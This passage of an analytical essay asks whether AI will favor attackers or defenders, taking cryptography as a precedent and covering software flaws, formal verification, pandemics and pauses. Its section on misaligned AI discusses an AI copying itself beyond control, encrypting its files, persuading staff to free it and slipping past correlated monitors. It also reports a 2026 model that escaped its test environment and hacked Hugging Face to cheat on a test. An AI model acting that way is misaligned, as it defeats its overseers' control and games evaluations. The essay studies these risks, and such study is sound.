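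Some attackers had already started, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17. OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to attract attackers, recorded a suspicious request about 16 hours before the fixes were released. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. This weakens OpenAI's claim, reported in *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did.

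The defenders still did well at first. By October 30 there had been no wave of break-ins. In the second week, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of attacks on decoy servers but no breaches, and as far as he could tell, none of the public attack code worked. But a later summary by OffSeq lists confirmed attacks, including some on Palo Alto Networks security devices. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

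The months of private preparation helped, but defenders were also lucky that the flaws were unusually hard to exploit. The repair was also incomplete. In late November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that gave attackers a similar way in. Old routers and storage devices also run PHP, and many will never receive an update.

People had found the PHP bugs two years before this emergency, so a better search would not have prevented it. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the bugs as old technical debt. The maintainers had judged them harmless given what attackers could do in 2024, and AI made that judgment out of date. Other projects probably have known bugs that they left unfixed for the same reason.

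### Memory-safe languages

Programmers can also prevent whole classes of flaws. This brings software closer to cryptography, because a better search does not help an attacker find a flaw that can't exist. The most important class is memory errors. In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, programmers must manage memory themselves. A mistake can let a program write past the end of the space it reserved, or keep using memory after giving it up. An attacker may be able to exploit such a mistake to take control of the program. Both PHP2Shell flaws were memory errors, and so are about two thirds of the flaws in the public catalog entries on Anthropic's November list.

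Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Go rule out most memory errors, either by blocking the build of a program that might contain them or by stopping the program before they do damage. Google has reported that these errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, as its programmers wrote more of their new code in such languages. They left most of the old code in place, and its remaining flaws became rarer as people found and fixed them.

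Memory-safe languages such as Rust don't prevent every vulnerability. Rust lets programmers turn off some checks in marked sections, which is often necessary in low-level code. Anthropic's list includes a memory error in Firecracker, which Amazon wrote in Rust. Memory safety also doesn't prevent logic errors. Mythos Preview found that wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, could accept forged certificates, which would let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The mistake was in how the library checked certificates, so a memory-safe language would probably not have caught it.

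### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can rule out errors of logic too. The programmer writes a specification, an exact mathematical description of what the program should do, and then proves that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas testing can cover only some. Another program checks every step of the proof.

The best-known example is the operating system kernel seL4. A kernel is the core program that controls what all other programs can do. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C match their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools, and is about 200,000 lines long. Later work extended it to the machine code that the processor runs and showed that the kernel can keep programs from reading or changing each other's data.

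This kind of separation lets a defender multiply an attacker's difficulties. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting through each of three independent barriers, the chance of getting through all three is one in a thousand. Adding barriers is the closest thing software has to adding key bits, and it helps explain why spyware for current phones costs millions. But each barrier takes years of work, and one flaw in a component they share can defeat several at once. A kernel proved correct makes such a failure much less likely.

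In a US military research project, hired attackers got full control of one computer system aboard an unmanned helicopter that used seL4, but they could not get from there into the systems that flew the helicopter.

Cryptographic code is especially suitable for proofs because it is short, rarely changes and has an exact specification. Firefox has used code from HACL*, a verified library, since 2017, and Chrome uses code from a similar project, Fiat-Crypto. HACL*'s proofs also show that secret values do not affect the sequence of instructions the code runs or the memory locations it uses. This removes the main source of the timing leaks that Kocher exploited.

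A proof covers only what its specification describes. Researchers had proved the security of the exchange that sets up keys on protected Wi-Fi networks, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef showed how to make devices reuse key material and expose their traffic. The proof was correct, but it did not specify when a device should start using a key. seL4's proof assumes that the processor works as documented. The Spectre attacks of 2018 showed that processors from all the major makers could leak secrets through the timing of work they did in advance and then discarded. A proof that code implements the P-256 curve correctly does not help if the curve itself is weak, as many cryptographers suspected in December 2026.

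The labor required has been the main obstacle to wider use of formal verification. At seL4's rate of about 435 lines per person-year, verifying the roughly 40 million lines of Linux would take about 92,000 person-years, even if the work grew only in proportion to the amount of code.

AI should be good at writing these proofs, because the checker rejects every invalid step and a model can keep trying without anyone reading its failed attempts. By late 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of new mathematical results. There is much less public evidence of how they have affected the cost of verifying a large program. Anthropic's May advice to defenders and the August industry letter both concentrate on faster patching, access controls and monitoring, and neither recommends proofs.

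Even if proofs became easier to produce, someone would still have to decide what to prove. A cipher needs only a short specification, but no one has a complete specification for a web browser, and people would have to agree on one before a model could prove that the code meets it. The most realistic near-term result is probably a small verified core, such as a kernel and a cryptographic library, surrounded by a lot of ordinary code that still needs patches.

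### Three forecasts about AI and cyber defense

In *Deception and Detection*, Maschmeyer (2026) makes the most direct case that AI favors defenders. He argues that attackers depend on creative deception, which is difficult for AI models, while defenders depend on recognizing patterns, which models do well. In an example of defensive pattern recognition from Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

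The first point looks weaker after the events of 2026. Exploiting a memory error takes technical skill but doesn't require deceiving a person. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. Maschmeyer's argument applies better to long spying operations, in which an intruder has to stay hidden for months from people looking for intruders.

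In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) doubts that the question has a single answer. He collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, then considers how AI might change each. Attackers need only one success and can choose when and whom to strike. But they must get through every layer of defense, and defenders design the networks and can monitor them. AI could strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, depending on the attacker, the target and the goal.

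Lohn identifies conditions under which defenders would gain more. According to a summary from CSET, his research center at Georgetown University, AI would have to do defensive work reliably, and defenders would have to keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. The patch counts suggest that open-source maintainers are not keeping up. Reliability may be a problem too. Withers notes that failures do less harm to attackers, especially those who don't mind collateral damage. A criminal can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten, but a hospital can't use one that occasionally shuts down its network.

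OpenAI's August 2026 industry letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, assumes defenders can still influence the outcome. It predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, as capable models spread around the world, and urges organizations to fix old weaknesses before then. It also calls for giving hospitals, water utilities and local governments money, trained people and access to AI. Some of its backers have a commercial interest in this advice because they sell the tools it recommends, but the slow pace of patching in 2026 supports their concern.

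The letter also says that some equipment can't be patched without interrupting essential services. It advises operators to protect this equipment in other ways, such as by restricting who can connect to it, and to check that the protection works. It asks security companies to measure their progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. Those figures would be better evidence of whether defenders are gaining on attackers than the number of flaws AI has found, because attackers can find the same flaws.

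## What does the precedent imply for claims that advanced AI will favor defense?

People who cite cryptography as a precedent for AI rarely write the argument out. It needs something like these steps:

1. Cryptography came to favor defenders as it matured.
2. It did so for reasons that could also apply elsewhere.
3. Those reasons do apply to the contests that advanced AI will change most, including those over computer systems, disease and the control of AI itself.
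4. Those contests will therefore favor defenders too, once the technology matures.
5. The world can get through the years before that without irreversible harm.
6. Developing advanced AI will therefore leave defenders better off.

Cryptography did come to favor defenders, at least against direct attacks on strong symmetric ciphers. The reasons could plausibly apply elsewhere. But the history of ciphers can't support step 3, because it contains no evidence about viruses or AI systems. Supporters also tend to skip step 5, which a reader could reject while accepting everything before it.

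A shorter version of the argument skips steps 2 and 3. It uses cryptography as evidence of what technologies generally do, regardless of why cryptography came to favor defenders.

### What can one example show?

Suppose there are 20 important technologies, and someone thinks it equally likely that half of them or only a tenth end up favoring defenders. If they pick one at random and it favors defenders, the probability that half do rises from 50 to 83 percent. But the commenter who offered encryption as a counterexample to Tabarrok did not pick at random. A search through all 20 would find an example in either case, because even a tenth of 20 is two, so finding one leaves the probability at 50 percent.

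Cryptography is also an odd sample because the term refers to the defender's tools, much as "vaccines" or "locks" would. Defenders have had far more mixed results in the wider contest over private information.

Nuclear weapons could be cited as a precedent for the opposite conclusion, that maturing technology favors attackers. Eighty years after Hiroshima, no country can reliably stop a large missile attack. If interceptors destroyed 90 percent of 1,000 incoming warheads, 100 would still arrive, and the attacker could stay ahead of better interceptors by adding warheads or cheap decoys.

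Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although nobody has built a good defense against one. Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, and that only nine states have the weapons. Many strategists also think a first strike became less tempting in the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had missiles, such as those on submarines, that would survive one, though their cities were still vulnerable.

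Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people today.

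Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and international cooperation. He leaves open whether this is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He also allows that destruction may keep the advantage in some fields "even at technological maturity." Step 4 would fail in those fields, however long people waited. But the battery bomb is imaginary, and his argument shows only that such technologies are possible, not that they are common.

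If Tabarrok is right that the balance between attack and defense rarely changes, cryptography and nuclear weapons are both poor guides. Besides cyberattacks and war deaths, he cited the price of reading a human genome, which fell by a factor of about a million without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. He suggested that the balance is stable because attackers usually have something to defend too. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to keep other hackers out, so a new tool for either attack or defense helps both sides.

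If he is right, cryptography is an exception, and the default forecast for AI is little change. But his evidence is weaker than it looks. Death rates are a poor measure of the balance between offense and defense, since trenches and machine guns gave defenders a huge advantage in the First World War, which was still one of the deadliest wars on his chart. The chart also uses a logarithmic scale, so a rate that looks "stable" varies between roughly 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. A swing of that size in pandemic deaths would be catastrophic even if the average later returned to normal. His explanation also doesn't cover a lone attacker who has nothing to defend.

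### Five features behind the cipher's advantage

Counting examples settles very little, so the argument has to rest on step 3. Supporters need to show that AI contests share the features that gave cryptography's defenders their advantage. These five seem to have mattered most:

1. The defender can widen the cost gap at will. One more key bit doubles the attacker's search and costs the user almost nothing.
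2. The defender chooses the problem. A cipher's designers decide what an attacker has to solve, and they can abandon a weak design before anyone depends on it.
3. People can check results. Researchers can try most practical attacks on test keys, which harms nobody.
4. Updates are cheap. Browser makers, for example, can switch most of their users to a new method.
5. People can survive failures. When researchers broke DES, its users lost some secrets and moved to another cipher.

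Some of the conditions that favor defenders in cryptography are missing even in parts of that field. Designers of public-key methods have only a few known problems to build on, and some hardware can't be updated at all. Software is also easy to update, but software security has no equivalent of adding a bit to a key, which doubles the work of a brute-force search.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that most AI systems are neutral in themselves, and that the same system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. They expect attackers to have the easier job in many fields, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Step 3 therefore has to be checked separately for each field.

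### Engineered pathogens

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. But Amodei has limited hopes for one remedy, defense against a biological attack that has already begun, because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly.

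Delay is harmful in a pandemic because infections can multiply quickly. If they double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set the ambitious goal of getting vaccines or other protection to people around the world within a month of a pandemic's start. Even if the world met that goal, infections would have time to double ten times.

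Defenders would do better to stop an outbreak from growing at all, which happens when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose a pathogen normally spreads from each person to six others. If cleaner indoor air prevents 60 percent of infections and masks prevent 60 percent of the rest, the number falls to

6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.96

and the outbreak slowly dies out. Protective measures multiply here, somewhat as key bits do. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends this way. Air filters have already cut transmission, and it is enough for 60 percent of people to wear a mask when a pocket device detects the virus and to stay home when they test positive.

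This is the best argument that biological defense could have an advantage like the cipher's, but it is a weak one. Adding a bit to a key takes almost no extra computation, while adding a layer of protection against infection may require new equipment in every school and bus. An attacker could also respond with a more contagious pathogen. If each infected person would normally infect 12 others, the same two measures would still leave each infecting almost two, and the outbreak would keep growing.

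Defenders can't redesign the human body whenever someone finds a new way to attack it. Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Existing enzymes might not be able to break it down, so it could spread without limit. Scientists are very uncertain whether anyone could create it or what it would do. Defenders have some control over people's surroundings, and both Amodei and Buterin recommend germ-killing ultraviolet light and cleaner air, which can work against pathogens nobody has identified yet.

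Public testing greatly improved ciphers, but it would be reckless for biological defenses, because a contest to design the most dangerous pathogen would create the danger it was meant to prevent. Biological defenses are also slow to update. Scientists can quickly adapt an mRNA vaccine to a new virus, but making and delivering billions of doses takes longer, and people may die in the meantime.

Amodei thinks technology could shift the balance toward defense, but until it does, he would rely mainly on prevention. Anthropic runs filters that detect and block answers related to biological weapons, and for some models these account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of running them. He also wants companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. A single careless supplier or AI company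 can undermine this kind of prevention.

He thinks the best objection to his worry is that few people who could use AI to make a plague would try. Until now, people with the skill to make one have usually had careers and a lot to lose. He calls this flimsy protection, because AI could give the skill to people who have the motive, and one such person would be enough. He is more hopeful about computer security, where he thinks defenders might keep up with AI attacks if they invest enough.

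### Misaligned AI systems

In cryptography, the defender is whoever wants to keep the secret. When the threat is a misaligned AI system, who counts as the defender depends on how far events have gone.

Developers are the defenders while they control the AI system, and their position is somewhat like a cipher designer's. They choose how to train it, what it can connect to and which actions need a person's approval. If it fails a test, they can retrain it or switch it off.

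If an AI system has copied itself to computers its developers don't control, people have to find those copies and shut them down. In the technical sense, those people are then the attackers and the AI system is the defender. It could encrypt its files and messages with the same free software that everyone else uses, as ransomware gangs do, and the advantage cryptography gives defenders would then work against the people trying to stop it.

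The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, from The Course Correct, has a way to analyze contests in which either side might strike first. One of its invented countries must spend three times as much to attack its neighbor as the neighbor spends on defense. But to defend itself, it must spend six times as much as the neighbor spends on attack. Multiplying the two ratios gives

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

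A result below 1 means that each side does relatively better by attacking, even though this country is at a disadvantage whether it attacks or defends. People facing a dangerous AI system could be in a similar position. They might easily switch it off early but be unable to protect every computer, laboratory and power station from it later.

A more capable attacker can also look for a different way in. Testing 2^128 keys takes the same number of steps however clever the codebreaker is, so cleverness helps only if there is a shortcut or a way around the cipher. Nobody knows how to guarantee an AI system's restrictions in a similar way. An AI on a sealed computer might persuade an employee to let it out. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin illustrates this by asking readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. He thinks most adults could eventually talk the child into signing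 a paper that set them free.

*Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that people are at a disadvantage against a far more intelligent system because they can't predict what it would invent, let alone prepare a defense. By itself this is an argument from ignorance, since unknown inventions could help defenders too. The argument is much stronger if only the misaligned system can make such inventions.

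Developers could try to widen the gap by adding monitors, which are often other AI models that look for suspicious behavior. If each monitor misses one dangerous action in ten and their mistakes are independent, ten monitors together miss one in ten billion. But if all ten miss the same 1 percent of dangerous actions, perhaps because they learned from similar data, adding more monitors like them won't bring the miss rate below 1 percent. Key bits in a sound cipher don't have this problem, because each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to search, however long the key already is.

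Checking an AI model is also harder than checking a cipher. A developer can confirm that a model passed a test, but not that it would behave the same way with more freedom. The Course Correct argues that engineers usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and fixing what goes wrong, but that it would be foolish to do this with a superintelligent system that might be misaligned.

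An incident in 2026 gives some evidence about less capable systems. An OpenAI model found an unknown flaw, escaped its closed test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer considers the incident encouraging because Hugging Face used AI agents to detect the intrusion almost at once. But the model was easy to notice because it took 17,600 actions in four days and tried one vulnerability after another. A more careful intruder might have left far less to detect, and nobody can count the intrusions that went unnoticed. Hugging Face also had trouble investigating because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked its requests, so it had to use Chinese models.

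The comparison with cryptography fits best before an AI system is released or escapes, when developers can still choose the problem and recover from mistakes, because people might not get another attempt afterward.

### Should people build defenses first?

Under his "d/acc" agenda, Buterin wants people to deliberately speed up protective technologies and avoid giving one government or company control over them. He doesn't assume that technologies favor defenders as they mature. In his view, one generation of technology often causes a problem and the next solves it, but only because people decide to solve it. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it.

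Buterin also gives a political reason for favoring defense. When people can protect themselves, they have less need of a powerful authority to protect them, and he thinks mountains helped Switzerland keep its decentralized government for this reason. Cryptography is one of his main examples. A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone is a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen, so a website could keep out fake accounts without collecting passports. Bostrom describes a very different remedy for the worst cases, in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors. Buterin objects to such schemes because the people in charge may become the danger themselves.

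The Course Correct argued in 2026 that enthusiasm for defensive technology has gone too far, calling it a "cult of the defensive". In one of its examples, a country builds impenetrable walls to keep out an invader. Another neighbor has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon but has never used it, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, making an attack by this neighbor more likely. Missile defenses raise a similar problem, because a country that can stop retaliation has less to lose by striking first. The essay concludes that peace depends more on alliances and institutions than on inventions.

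The essay's criticism is strongest when applied to rival states. Better ventilation in schools doesn't threaten anyone, and a terrorist who wants to start a pandemic is unlikely to feel provoked by it. The essay accepts that some defensive work is very promising, especially in biology, so it disagrees with Buterin more about how much technology can do by itself than about air filters.

A defensive technology also has to reach the people who need it. *the dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of who "us" is when people say that AI will defend us. Attackers can use one method against many weak targets, while a defense has to work in each messy setting. A large bank can manage that, but a lone volunteer maintaining old software often can't. Encryption largely avoided this problem because it came free inside phones and browsers.

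Maschmeyer expects AI to benefit attackers at first, while slow-moving organizations put off using it, and defenders to gain a lasting advantage once they catch up. He warns that this advantage "will not come by itself" and that small and medium-sized companies will probably be the easiest targets in the meantime.

### Hurry through or wait?

If an offense-favored period lies between today's AI and a safer future, people could try to get through it quickly, or they could stop before it and prepare. The history of cryptography offers some support for both approaches. Codebreakers had the advantage for about a thousand years after al-Kindi, and the world got through it, but mainly because a stolen letter rarely endangered everyone. Defenders were better prepared for quantum computers. Without a pause in quantum research, they had replacement standards ready before anyone could build a machine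 large enough to break the old methods.

To illustrate what the choice depends on, suppose the dangerous period would last ten years, with a 2 percent chance of an irreversible catastrophe each year.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No change: ten years at 2 percent | 18 percent |
| Progress twice as fast, same yearly risk: five years at 2 percent | 10 percent |
| Progress twice as fast, double the yearly risk: five years at 4 percent | 18 percent |
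| Five-year pause before the period at 0.2 percent, then ten years at 1 percent thanks to better defenses | 10 percent |
| Five-year pause during the period with no defensive work: 15 years at 2 percent | 26 percent |
| Five-year pause during the period at 2 percent, then ten years at 1 percent thanks to better defenses | 18 percent |

Speeding up the transition reduces the danger only if the danger depends on how long the transition lasts. If most of the danger comes from each new capability, or from defenders having too little time to respond to it, moving faster concentrates the same danger in fewer years. The case for speed also depends on steps 4 and 5 of the argument, that the end state is safer and that the world survives the transition. In software, where maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws that AI has reported to them, finding flaws faster could easily make things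 worse for a while.

The case for waiting depends on different facts, including that the dangerous period hasn't started, because a pause during that period does much less good. Whether it has started probably varies by field. AI-led cyberattacks already happen, but the mass-casualty biological attack that Amodei fears hasn't happened.

Some defensive work could continue during a pause in AI development, since engineers can install air filters, screen DNA orders and repair software without stronger models. But researchers who study how to control more capable AI may need such systems to test their ideas, so a pause could slow them down too. The effect on defense depends largely on what the pause forbids. The reported halts in AI cryptography research might delay the discovery of new attacks, but they could also stop companies from testing replacement algorithms.

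A pause works only if rivals pause too. If one country pauses and another doesn't, the dangerous period arrives at about the same time, and the country that paused may face it with weaker tools. Buterin warns that a slowdown is unstable because whoever cheats most successfully gets ahead. He also notes that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons have worked so far, so he thinks restraint can work for a while, but not forever.

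PauseAI argues that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity, biology and unknown technologies, and concludes that people should not build such AI. It makes an exception for fake media, because digital signatures could help people recognize genuine recordings. A signature shows who published a recording, but not whether it is honest. If PauseAI is right about those fields, that is a reason not to enter the dangerous period, but its conclusion still depends on whether everyone else can be kept out.

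Buterin came to support both faster defensive work and the ability to pause. Critics argued that his plan might suit a world with 50 years to prepare, but that superintelligence could be only about six years away. He found this the most convincing objection to his 2023 essay. In *d/acc* he first proposes making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. If that isn't enough, he wants governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment.

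One way to do this would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless they receive three digital signatures each week from three major international bodies. The signatures would not name particular chips, so the bodies could not shut down one country's chips while leaving another's running. The scheme would itself depend on cryptography, because anyone who had secretly broken the chips' signature method could forge the weekly approval and keep their own chips running.

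Buterin calls this a stopgap because he expects that whatever takes a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years. The pause helps only if people use it to build defenses that still work after it ends. A government planning such a pause would therefore need to decide beforehand which defenses it was waiting for and how it would know they worked.
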